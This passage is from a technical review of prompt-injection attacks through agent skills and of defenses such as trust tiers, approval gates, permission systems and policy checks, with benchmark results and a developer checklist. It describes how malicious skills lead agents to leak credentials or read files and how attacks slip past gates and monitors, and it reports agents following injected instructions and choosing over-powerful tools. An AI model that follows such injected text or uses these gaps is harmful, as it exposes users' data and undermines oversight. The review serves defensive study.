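The runs behind this total used permissive settings with nobody present to approve actions. Developers build these agents to follow skills, so running a skill's command is partly intended behavior. Wang and colleagues call it a trust failure because the framework had not validated the text for that use, obtained the user's consent or tracked where the text came from. The total also depends on how many paths an agent has and how well the search explored them. The search found 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and one in Agent Zero, but Agent Zero isn't necessarily safer.

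The researchers also took the 104 attacks that had succeeded as skills and pasted the same instructions into an ordinary user message, where only 33 worked. On OpenClaw, whose built-in instructions require the model to check the list of installed skills and follow any that match, only one of 24 attacks worked as a pasted message. Starting from attacks that had already succeeded as skills probably exaggerates the gap, but the results still suggest that a model is more likely to follow a stranger's text when the framework presents it as a skill.

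Published skills use many of the paths that TrustProbe flagged. In tests with 633 of these skills, 743 of 2,963 runs (25%) carried the skill's own content along one of them. The researchers then turned copies of 15 such skills into complete attacks with small edits, and some of these attacks sent credentials to a server posing as the attacker's. A framework can't simply close these paths, because legitimate skills need them.

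### The replay under strict approval settings

Wang and colleagues next tested whether approval controls would have stopped the attacks. Pochi, Agent Zero and DB-GPT had no configurable controls in the mode tested, so the researchers excluded 15 vulnerabilities. For the other 89, they repeated each attack with the same skill and model, under the strictest approval settings that work without a person present. An agent that asked for approval got either a rejection or no answer. Of the 89 attacks, 31 (35%) still worked.

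| Agent | Working attacks, permissive settings | Working attacks, strict approval settings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 24 | 22 |
| OpenCode | 17 | 0 |
| Hermes Agent | 16 | 1 |
| Kimi Code CLI | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen Code | 8 | 1 |
| Cline | 7 | 0 |
| Pi Coding Agent | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral Vibe | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 89 | 31 |

OpenClaw accounts for most of the surviving attacks. In the other seven agents, only 9 of 65 attacks (14%) survived, so approval controls can work well when developers apply them consistently.

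According to the logs, controls blocked 40 of the 58 attacks that failed. The other 18 did not recur, perhaps because the model happened to take a different route, and Wang and colleagues don't credit the controls with stopping them. If all 18 could succeed on another attempt, the share of working attacks would rise to 49 of 89, or 55%.

In nine of the 31 surviving cases, the user's rule covered the operation but the framework never checked it. Six of these were in Kimi Code CLI, which accepted deny rules in its settings file but had no startup code to load them, so its gate compared every call with an empty list. The other three were in OpenClaw, which checked its approval settings on two of its routes for running commands but not on the default local route. Users of either agent could have read their settings and concluded that they were protected. Zeph's old `file_write` rule also failed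 without warning, because it matched no tool.

In the remaining 22 cases, the controls worked as designed but did not cover the operation. In 19 of these, OpenClaw's approval settings governed shell commands but not the file tools, so 13 attacks could still read files and another six could still change them. An option to confine the file tools to the workspace was off by default. The researchers' gate for Pi Coding Agent, based on the developers' example, blocked shell commands, writing and editing, but not reading. Hermes blocked its terminal tool, but its file-search tool started a shell internally, which the gate could not block. Qwen Code had a similar gap.

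Reading files was the least protected operation, with 14 of 20 such attacks still working. According to Wang and colleagues, the policies sort tools by whether they change anything, so they allow reading even when an attacker chooses the file. Zeph's quarantine also leaves the `read` tool available.

The counts support a rough guess at what quarantine might have prevented. Zeph's deny list targets shell commands, file changes and web access, which together with the one code injection make up 77 of the 104 vulnerabilities. The other 27, all file exposures, would remain, although a secret that appears in the conversation does less damage if the agent has no tool for sending it out. IronClaw's allow list would also block file reading. Both estimates assume that the gate covers every path, which the replay gives good reason to doubt.

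The study did not test trust tiers as such. A different model might refuse more of the attacks or find routes that this one missed. The replay also did not test interactive use, in which a person might reject a suspicious request or approve it out of habit. For OpenClaw, the researchers tightened only the approval settings for commands. Removing the file tools through OpenClaw's separate tool rules would probably have stopped many of the 19 attacks.

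### Relying on the model to refuse

If the gate fails to block an attack, the model may still detect it and refuse to carry it out. Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that these refusals are too unreliable to be the main defense.

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, hid malicious instructions in 23 otherwise legitimate skills and paired them with ordinary tasks, for 202 combinations. They tested models, mostly from late 2025, in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In 76 combinations the instruction was plainly harmful, such as encrypting the user's documents and deleting the originals. In the other 126, whether the instruction was harmful depended on context. For example, an instruction to back up every document to a certain server is sensible if the user's company runs the server, but it lets an attacker steal the documents if the attacker runs it.

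The plainly harmful instructions succeeded in 8.5% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is larger than Haiku, carried out 46% of them, so a larger model was not always safer. An attacker can also succeed more often by trying different positions for an instruction. When the researchers tried five positions in the same file, at least one worked for 39% of the instructions with GPT-5.2 and 75% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

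For the context-dependent instructions, most models had success rates above 50%. The researchers then added a security policy to the model's instructions. When the policy expressly prohibited the action, the average rate across three models fell from 47% to 26%. When it expressly authorized the action, the rate should have risen, but the average was 43%, slightly lower than with no policy. The models evidently did not reliably understand what the policy permitted.

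Context-dependent attacks succeeded 72% of the time when the harmful part was in a script and 54% when it was in plain text. The script attacks often worked because the model ran the script without reading it. Quarantine avoids this problem if it blocks access to the shell. Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating skills as untrusted by default and giving each one as few powers as possible, but they did not test those measures.

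AgentTrap, published by Zhuang and colleagues in May 2026, has 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. Ten of the malicious tasks use real skills from ClawHub, and the researchers built the rest by adding attacks to popular skills. They tested each model with a minimal set of tools, and tested most models in a full agent framework as well. In both setups, the agent's actions ran in a sandbox, and the researchers judged the complete record of each run. The table shows how many of the 91 attacks succeeded and how many the agent explicitly blocked or refused.

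| Model | Succeeded, minimal tools | Refused, minimal tools | Framework | Succeeded, framework | Refused, framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43 | 0 | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 55 | 0 | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | 27 | 1 | Claude Code | 72 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 30 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 |

With minimal tools, attacks succeeded most often against Kimi K2.6 (75 of 91) and GLM 5.1 (73). Both models rarely refused (five and ten times, respectively). The researchers also tested GLM 5.1 and one other model in OpenClaw, but those runs were too unstable to be informative.

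Attacks can fail even when the model doesn't refuse them. With minimal tools, GPT-5.4-mini refused none of the 91 attacks, but 48 still failed, usually because the agent never reached the harmful step. Codex CLI helped the same model get further, and 21 more attacks succeeded. Sonnet's refusals and failures both rose in Claude Code, probably for the same reason. A more capable framework can therefore make a model that rarely refuses attacks more dangerous.

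Models refused obvious tricks, such as hidden text, more often than harmful steps that looked like routine setup. Changes to settings and connections to MCP servers were among the most successful attacks, because the agent treated them as part of the task. The stock-price skill's setup script would fall into this group.

When Zhuang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini review the skills' files before installation, it flagged 80 of the 91 malicious packages and only two of the 50 harmless ones. The same model refused at most two attacks while doing a user's task. The review prompt drew on known attacks and the researchers' own expertise, so the model might do worse elsewhere. But a model seems much better at spotting an attack when that is its only job, which favors deciding whether to trust a skill before the task starts.

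Somewhat newer models are still vulnerable. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on attacks that use two malicious skills. One skill plants something in a file, and the other gets the agent to act on it in a later session. The attacks succeeded in 47% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. In 53% of all runs, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might have noticed nothing wrong.

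### Tests with and without limits

No published test appears to compare the same agent on the same skills with and without tool limits based on provenance. Such a comparison would provide the best evidence for trust tiers. Several experiments are similar, but each tests a different type of limit or gives the model information without restricting its tools.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested limits based on what a skill needs. Two researchers used the clean versions of 50 skills from Skill-Inject to write a list of permissions for each skill. Three agents then used the malicious versions while SkillGuard blocked actions that were not on the list. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

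| Agent and model | Context-dependent attacks, without and with SkillGuard | Obvious attacks, without and with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 78%, 54% | 56%, 36% |
| Codex CLI (GPT-5.4-mini) | 24%, 6% | 48%, 14% |
| Claude Code (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 4%, 2% | 6%, 4% |
| Overall | 35%, 21% | 37%, 18% |

SkillGuard roughly halved the success of obvious attacks and was slightly less effective against other attacks. The researchers automatically approved every request that the permission list covered, so a careful user might have stopped more attacks. But protection could also be weaker in practice, because experts wrote these lists from clean skills, and a malicious author would write one that allows the attack.

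The attacks that got through mostly used permissions the skill legitimately needed. For example, an email skill forwarded the user's whole inbox to another address, and a document skill changed politically sensitive words. A trust tier has the same weakness once the user promotes a skill, because it controls which tools the agent has, not how the agent uses them. SkillGuard's format includes an optional trust tier for each skill, but Pan and colleagues report no comparison between tiers.

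*SkillScope* (2026) describes a system that limits a skill's actions based on the user's current request, because an action can be appropriate for one task and excessive for another. The system looks for excessive actions in test runs and then restricts them. The restrictions prevented 89% of the excessive actions that the system had already identified, so this figure doesn't measure how well the method would stop an unfamiliar attack.

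Other experiments give the model information about trust and let it decide what to do. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied a proposed standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. They gave each tool a green, yellow or red trust label but deliberately blocked nothing. Attacks hidden in tool descriptions succeeded 71 times out of 80 with the labels and 69 times without them. Part of the reason is that the labels were wrong. Any script on a page could register a tool and get credentials for it, so malicious tools could qualify as trusted. The result shows that a label based on weak evidence of a tool's origin can mislead a model, but it leaves open what accurate labels would do.

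Adding a separate model that read the tool descriptions and had no tools of its own reduced successful attacks to zero. An attacker who knew that model's instructions got past it in 15 of 16 cases by moving the attack from the description to the tool's name.

The same experiments offer evidence on how long a restriction should last. In one attack, a tool on a web page returned text that told the agent to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Removing the tool reduced the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the tool's text was still in the conversation. When Lee and colleagues also withdrew trust from that text, the success rate fell to zero. Each condition had only 20 runs, but the result supports keeping a session in quarantine after an untrusted skill stops being active.

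A warning can work much better than a label if it tells the model to do something specific. Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, planted a malicious tool and added a note requiring the model to inspect the tool's code before using it, and to refuse if it could not. The share of runs in which the model at least partly complied with the attack fell from 91% to 9%. A note that only required checking the tool's provenance was much less effective. Even with the code-inspection note in place, the share rose to 62% when the agent's memory contained a false record that the user had already approved the tool. A second note saying that the memory was unverified lowered it to 4%. Han concludes that such notes can supplement permissions and sandboxes but not replace them. The same presumably applies to the notices that Zeph and IronClaw attach to untrusted skills.

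Liao and colleagues got better results from provenance by combining it with a review of each action. Their system records which skill influenced a file and shows the agent that record when the agent later reads the file. Before the agent submits or sends anything through a monitored tool, a second model compares the action with the user's request and advises the agent. In three agents, this reduced the attack success rate from 70% to 11%. The agent could still ignore the advice, so the result supports tracking provenance but does not measure how well a tool restriction holds.

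Together, these experiments make it likely that a well-built tier would prevent many attacks, but they can't show how many. A direct test would need malicious and harmless skills in each tier, including some malicious skills that a user has promoted by mistake.

### A checklist for developers

The gaps that TrustProbe exposed suggest four checks for any framework with trust tiers:

1. Confirm that the rules have loaded. Forbid a harmless tool, such as one that tells the time, then restart the framework and check that it refuses a call to that tool. This would have revealed the empty rule list in Kimi Code CLI.
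2. Use one shared gate. Place it next to the code that starts programs, opens files and connects to the network, and search the source code for any function that does these things without going through it.
3. Cover every path. Try the same forbidden command from a chat, a scheduled job, a sub-agent and any remote connection. Then run each permitted tool and record which programs it starts, since a file search may open a shell.
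4. Include reads. Put a fake password in a file outside the workspace and check whether a session in quarantine can read it. If the tier allows some reading, test the limits on which files the agent can open.

A developer can run most of these checks without a language model by sending tool calls straight to the framework. This makes the results repeatable and prevents a test from passing just because the model never tried the forbidden action. In each test, that action should first succeed with the restriction off, and the test should count as a pass only if the log records a refusal with the restriction on.

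## Usefulness against containment: what the restrictions cost

Most skills are honest, so most of the cost of quarantine falls on people who were never in danger.

### Three skills in quarantine

Suppose a user has installed three skills by unknown authors. The first is a writing guide, which contains rules for clear prose but no scripts. The second is a test runner, which has the agent run a program's tests, read the failures and correct the code. The third is a web researcher, which has the agent find sources, open them and write a summary with links. The table shows what each skill can still do under the rules of Zeph and IronClaw.

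| Skill | Quarantined in Zeph | "Installed" in IronClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Writing guide | Reads a draft from the disk and suggests changes in the chat | Suggests changes to text the user pastes in |
| Test runner | Reads the code and tests but can't run or correct them | Explains code and test results the user pastes in |
| Web researcher | Plans a search and summarizes files already on the disk | Plans a search and summarizes text the user pastes in |

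The writing guide remains almost fully usable. In Zeph, the user has to copy the changes into the file, because the deny list includes `write` and `edit`. IronClaw also withholds file reading, so any examples a guide keeps in a second file might be unavailable.

The test runner can no longer do its main job. The user can run the tests in a terminal and paste the results into the chat, but fixing one bug might take several rounds.

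The web researcher loses even more, since Zeph blocks its own page-fetching tools and every MCP tool. If the model can't open any sources, it may write the summary from memory, with outdated facts or links that don't exist. This can be worse than a skill that doesn't start at all, because the failure is less obvious.

### How many skills need the withheld tools

Many public skills resemble the test runner more than the writing guide. Pandey and colleagues found signs of shell use in half of listings, file reading in 35%, file writing in 31% and network access in 31%. Seven in ten had at least one capability that the researchers class as elevated. Zeph's quarantine would therefore probably remove at least one capability from five to seven in ten of these skills.

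Quarantine wouldn't necessarily make every affected skill useless, since a skill that can use a shell may not need one for every task. The researchers also gave each listing an exposure score, which measures how far its capabilities reach. Of the 3,128 listings that scored zero, mostly prose guides and reference material, at least 1,250 still had an elevated capability. Quarantining those might inconvenience their users while preventing little harm.

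Test runs don't show reliably how often skills use the tools. The researchers recorded shell use in only about one listing in 12, but most skills ran just once, and a single run covers little of what a skill can do. The agent may also use a shell even when the skill doesn't call for it. In a smaller group tested with and without the skill, the agent used the shell in both sets of runs.

The restrictions probably reduce the usefulness of popular skills the most. On ClawHub, 62% of the least downloaded listings carried some risk, compared with 70% of the most downloaded, and the other marketplace showed a similar rise. The researchers attribute this to widely adopted skills doing more. The loss also depends on the marketplace, because some have a larger share of skills that include scripts, as *Context Matters* reports.

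### A simple comparison for one tool

A framework can deny a tool to an extension, allow it, or ask the user each time. A rough calculation shows when each choice makes sense. Let n be the number of tasks for which the user wants the tool, b the benefit per task and c the cost of answering one prompt. Let p be the chance that the extension is malicious, L the loss if it does its harm, and s the chance that a person who is asked stops the harm. The expected values are then:

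- denying the tool: 0
- allowing it: nb − pL
- asking each time: n(b − c) − p(1 − s)L

Suppose, for illustration, that the user has 50 tasks for the test runner, each worth $2, and that each prompt takes 20 cents' worth of attention. The skill has a 1% chance of being malicious, and an attack would cost $20,000.

Allowing the shell yields 50 × 2 − 0.01 × 20,000 = −$100. Asking the user yields 50 × 1.80 = $90, minus the expected loss from attacks the user fails to stop. If the user stops 60% of attacks, that loss is 0.01 × 0.4 × 20,000 = $80, and asking nets $10. If the user stops only half, the loss is $100 and asking nets −$10, so denying the tool would be better.

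Asking is better than denying here only if s is above 0.55. It is better than allowing if s is above 0.05, because the prompts cost $10 in total and each percentage point of s prevents $2 of expected loss. Asking an inattentive user is therefore usually better than having no check, but often worse than denying.

The result is very sensitive to p. The next table sets p to the example's 1% and to two marketplace estimates from earlier, 0.3% and 3.3%, and keeps the other numbers the same. The last column uses 13.6%, the share of testers in Anthropic's study who refused a dangerous command.

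| Chance the skill is malicious | Deny | Allow | Ask, s = 0.6 | Ask, s = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $0 | +$40 | +$66 | +$38 |
| 1% | $0 | −$100 | +$10 | −$83 |
| 3.3% | $0 | −$560 | −$174 | −$480 |

At 0.3%, every other choice is better than denying the tool, and for the inattentive user the prompts aren't quite worth the trouble. At 3.3%, denying is best even for the attentive user, who would have to stop more than 86% of attacks to make asking worthwhile. Researchers' estimates of the true share differ by about this much, so the calculation can't show that one default is right for everyone. A marketplace average is also a poor estimate for any particular skill, since a known publisher or a suspicious scan result changes the odds.

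The model leaves out several things that matter:

- **Combinations of tools.** Reading a file and opening a web page may each look harmless, but together they can leak the file. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, makes the same point about whole systems, in which one agent can write to a place that a more powerful agent reads. Adding up separate calculations for each tool would miss this risk.
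- **Honest mistakes.** A careless skill can delete files too, so p understates the chance of harm.
- **Unequal losses.** An expected value treats a 1% chance of losing $20,000 like a certain loss of $200. Someone who can't afford to lose $20,000 should be more cautious, and some of the loss may fall on other people whose data the agent can reach.
- **Changing attention.** The model keeps s constant, but people become less careful as prompts accumulate, so a larger n may reduce s.
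- **What users do after a refusal.** Denying is worth exactly 0 only if the user gives up. Some will do the work by hand and keep part of the benefit. Others will remove the restriction.

### The pressure to promote

The user of a quarantined test runner is hindered by the restriction on every task but never sees the attacks it prevents. In Zeph, one command makes the skill trusted and restores all its tools. One environment variable sets the starting tier for newly imported skills, so an annoyed user could exempt all future skills from quarantine. The lowest-tier rule gives users another reason to lift quarantine, because one quarantined skill can remove shell access from trusted skills that are active at the same time.

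If users respond this way, a stricter tier can leave them less safe than a milder one. A user who might have accepted a shell restricted to one folder may instead promote the skill to full access. If they also change the default, the next skill gets full access without a separate decision.

No published study appears to measure how often people promote quarantined skills, or whether stricter tiers make them do it more. The best indirect evidence is Anthropic's data showing that many Claude Code users turn off approval prompts. But people may respond differently to quarantine, because it stops them outright instead of just interrupting them.

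*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) simulated three months of requests to an agent with access to a Gmail account. An impatient simulated user, who always chose "Always allow", answered only the first few prompts. After that, the agent had every permission it had asked for and never needed to ask again. Because the choices were simulated, the result shows the consequences of this habit but not how common it is among real users.

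Developers also grant too much access. Zhu and colleagues examined the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services and found six that requested more permissions than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permissions covering 50 operations when it needed only 32. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete emails, although its listed functions only read them. These results date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

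Unneeded permissions matter because agents tend to use them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six models chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases. A promoted skill may therefore lead to riskier actions even if its author never intended them.

### Limits that fit the task

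A better way to relieve the pressure is to make the restriction block fewer useful actions. A tier applies to whole tools, so it treats running a project's tests the same as running a stranger's installer. A finer limit could allow the tests but block the installer. In the calculation above, that would preserve most of b while reducing the loss an attack could cause.

Such limits follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs for its job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge them by how many legitimate actions they refuse, how much they burden users and how much delay they add, as well as by how many attacks they stop. Three systems have results on some of these measures.

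#### SkillScope

*SkillScope* limits a skill's actions to what the current request needs. One real skill, "deep-work", tracks periods of focused work and charts them. When a user asks only to see the chart, the skill also directs the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, along with details of the computer and its command history.

The system counts a sensitive action as excessive if the user's request doesn't authorize it or if the task can succeed without it. To find and restrict such actions, it works in four steps:

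1. It maps the actions in SKILL.md and the scripts, including the order in which they run and the data that passes between them. A language model marks those that seem to go beyond the skill's stated purpose.
2. For each marked action, it follows the routes through the map that lead there and writes realistic user requests to match them.
3. It runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the action removed. A model then judges whether the request authorized the action and whether the second run still achieved the user's goal.
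4. It rewrites the skill so that the action happens only when a request calls for it. "Send the report to Telegram" becomes, in effect, "send the report to Telegram if the user asked for this". Where a script mixes necessary and excessive steps, the system splits it up.

The researchers labeled 200 skills by hand, 100 of which had excessive actions. The system caught 95 of those and wrongly flagged six of the other 100. In a collection of 68,312 skills, it identified excessive actions in 6,590, or nearly one in ten.

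Rewriting the 95 skills the system had caught reduced cases of excessive action during a task from 472 to 54, the 89% drop mentioned earlier. The rewritten skills still completed all 249 legitimate tasks in the test, and in 236 of them the output was equivalent to the original. When the researchers deleted the excessive actions instead of rewriting the skills, the skills completed only 144 of the tasks (58%).

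The comparison with deletion is the closest available measure of the usefulness lost to a blunt restriction. A deleted action was sometimes what another user wanted, as when someone asks for a report on Telegram. Quarantine could reduce usefulness more, since it removes whole tools instead of single actions. However, all these skills already had excessive actions, so the 58% doesn't describe skills in general.

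The main weakness is that the new conditions are mostly sentences in SKILL.md that the agent's model has to follow. Some of the 54 remaining cases occurred because the model missed a condition among other complicated instructions. Zeph's gate, by contrast, blocks a shell command regardless of what the model has understood. Rewriting is therefore a good way to make a useful but overreaching skill safer, but it is a poor substitute for a gate when the skill's author is hostile.

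In Zeph, rewriting a skill's SKILL.md after installation would return the skill to quarantine, because the file's hash would change. A marketplace could avoid this by analyzing each version before publishing it. The analysis used about 47,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per skill, and a marketplace would have to pay for it only once per version.

#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places its limits outside the agent's model. A program checks every tool call against a policy that lists the permitted tools and the inputs each may receive. Anything the policy doesn't permit is forbidden.

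A language model writes the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An exact logical check then compares the old and new policies. If the new one permits only calls that the old one also permitted, it takes effect automatically. If it would permit anything more, someone has to approve it. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink:

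A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says. At first, the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service. This requires new tools, so it needs approval. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to messages sent to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if this fools the model that writes the policy, the check detects that sending email would be a new permission.

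The researchers tested this on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without the system and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before on both. In these tests, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to consider.

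Shi and colleagues also tested a simpler defense, in which a model chooses the tools for a task in advance and removes all others. It stopped fewer attacks than their system and reduced task completion more. Because it can only keep or remove a whole tool, it can't block an attacker's use of that tool without also blocking legitimate uses. A trust tier has the same problem, although it selects tools by the skill's origin instead of by the task.

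These results may not carry over fully to malicious skills. In the benchmarks, the user's request is honest and the attack arrives in an email or a web page. A skill's instructions, however, are meant to direct the agent's work. If a user asks how their shares did this week, the request doesn't mention a setup script, so the stock-price skill would immediately need an expansion to run one. Users of skills would probably see more approval requests than the 6% figure suggests, and they would have to judge a script written by a stranger.

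Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The researchers doubt that even a person could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. A tier provides that information, so the two methods could work together. Their system already supports fixed rules that a task's policy can't override. A framework could use the tier as the fixed rule and let each task's policy narrow it further.

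#### MiniScope

Zhu and colleagues built a system that limits an agent's access to online accounts such as email and calendars. These services already group their operations into permissions, such as "read mail" or "manage calendar". The system works out which permissions include others, then computes the smallest set that covers the agent's plan. If the user hasn't granted one of these permissions, the system prompts the user, who can allow it once or always.

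This added 1% to 6% to the time a request took. In the Gmail simulation, the system asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. A simulated user with some concern for security answered a quarter as many prompts as when each operation needed separate approval. Asking a language model to choose the permissions worked less well, because the models' choices permitted on average 1.04 to 2.19 times as many operations as the computed permissions.

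The smallest set of permissions isn't always unique. Suppose one permission lets an agent read every file in an account, and another lets it read and change the files in a single folder. Either would let the agent read a document in that folder, but neither includes the other. A program has to choose between them, and the right choice depends on whether the user worries more about leaks or damage. The MiniScope paper makes such choices with a cost formula but, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out, doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Trust tiers have a similar problem when one tier allows web access and another allows shell access.

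The system also assumes that each service's tools work as described. It can confine a confused agent, but it can't guarantee how a malicious MCP server's own tools will behave. It doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission the user has granted, either. The researchers considered finer permissions, such as access to a single Slack channel, but made them optional because too many questions might lead users to approve everything.

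| System | Effect on harm | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| SkillScope | Excessive actions fell from 472 to 54 | All 249 legitimate tasks completed |
| Progent | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | About as many tasks completed as without it; 6% of policy changes needed approval |
| MiniScope | Guarantees that calls stay within granted permissions; no attack success rate reported | 1–6% slower; confirmation on 18–60% of simulated requests |

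The rows aren't directly comparable because the systems faced different threats. Together they suggest that much of the loss of usefulness under quarantine comes from its coarse limits and isn't necessary for safety. But a tier works as soon as a skill arrives, while each of these systems needs more information, such as test runs of the skill, a model's interpretation of the task or a service's list of permissions.

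### Contain by default, or review and then trust

Some of the disagreement about tiers is about where to spend effort. One approach is to assume that any new extension may be harmful and limit what it can do. The other is to examine extensions thoroughly before people install them, then let the good ones run without restrictions.

Containment is useful because it doesn't depend on detecting dangerous skills. Scanners miss disguised attacks, skills change after review, and most of the powerful skills that Pandey and colleagues examined showed no sign of malice. Containment limits the damage from all of these, including skills that are carelessly written but not malicious.

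The case for review is that containment inconveniences every user every day to guard against a danger that few of them face. A single review can serve everyone who installs the same version. A reviewer can also consider what a skill is for, whereas a deny list applies the same restrictions to a test runner and a password thief. If users promote skills to a trusted tier whenever the restrictions annoy them, a default quarantine leads to trust without review, which is the worst combination.

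Review can be more selective than it usually is. Pandey and colleagues found only 397 listings that could both access credentials and send data over the network. An overlapping group of 628 listings combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. They consider both groups small enough to read by hand. They also suggest that marketplaces publish an independent profile of what each version can do, so reviewers don't have to rely on the author's description, but they have not built or tested such a system.

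*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recommends that marketplaces require a security review and that frameworks run scripts in a sandbox, with explicit permission required to access files, use the network or start other programs. It also warns marketplaces not to present skills as vetted when they have only scanned them, because a user may then promote a skill to a more trusted tier based on a scan that didn't cover the relevant problem.

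The earlier calculation helps to decide between the two. Suppose a review costs r and catches a malicious skill with probability q. If we ignore the small benefit lost when a review rejects a skill, reviewing and then allowing the tool yields nb − r − p(1 − q)L. If the review is as likely to stop an attack as the prompts are, reviewing is better than asking whenever r is less than nc, the total cost of the prompts. For example, if a review costs $20 and each prompt costs 20 cents, reviewing is better after 100 tasks, or much sooner if many users share the cost of the review.

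This favors containing a skill at first and reviewing it later. Someone trying a skill for the first time has little to gain from giving it shell access. With the numbers above, one task is worth $2 and the expected loss is $200. If the user likes the skill and expects to use it for months, the convenience that follows a careful review makes the review worth the effort.

This sequence works well for the writing guide, because the user can judge it without any of the withheld tools. But nobody can find out whether the test runner is any good without letting it run tests. For skills like that, a framework needs an option between refusal and promotion, such as a temporary sandbox containing a copy of the project.
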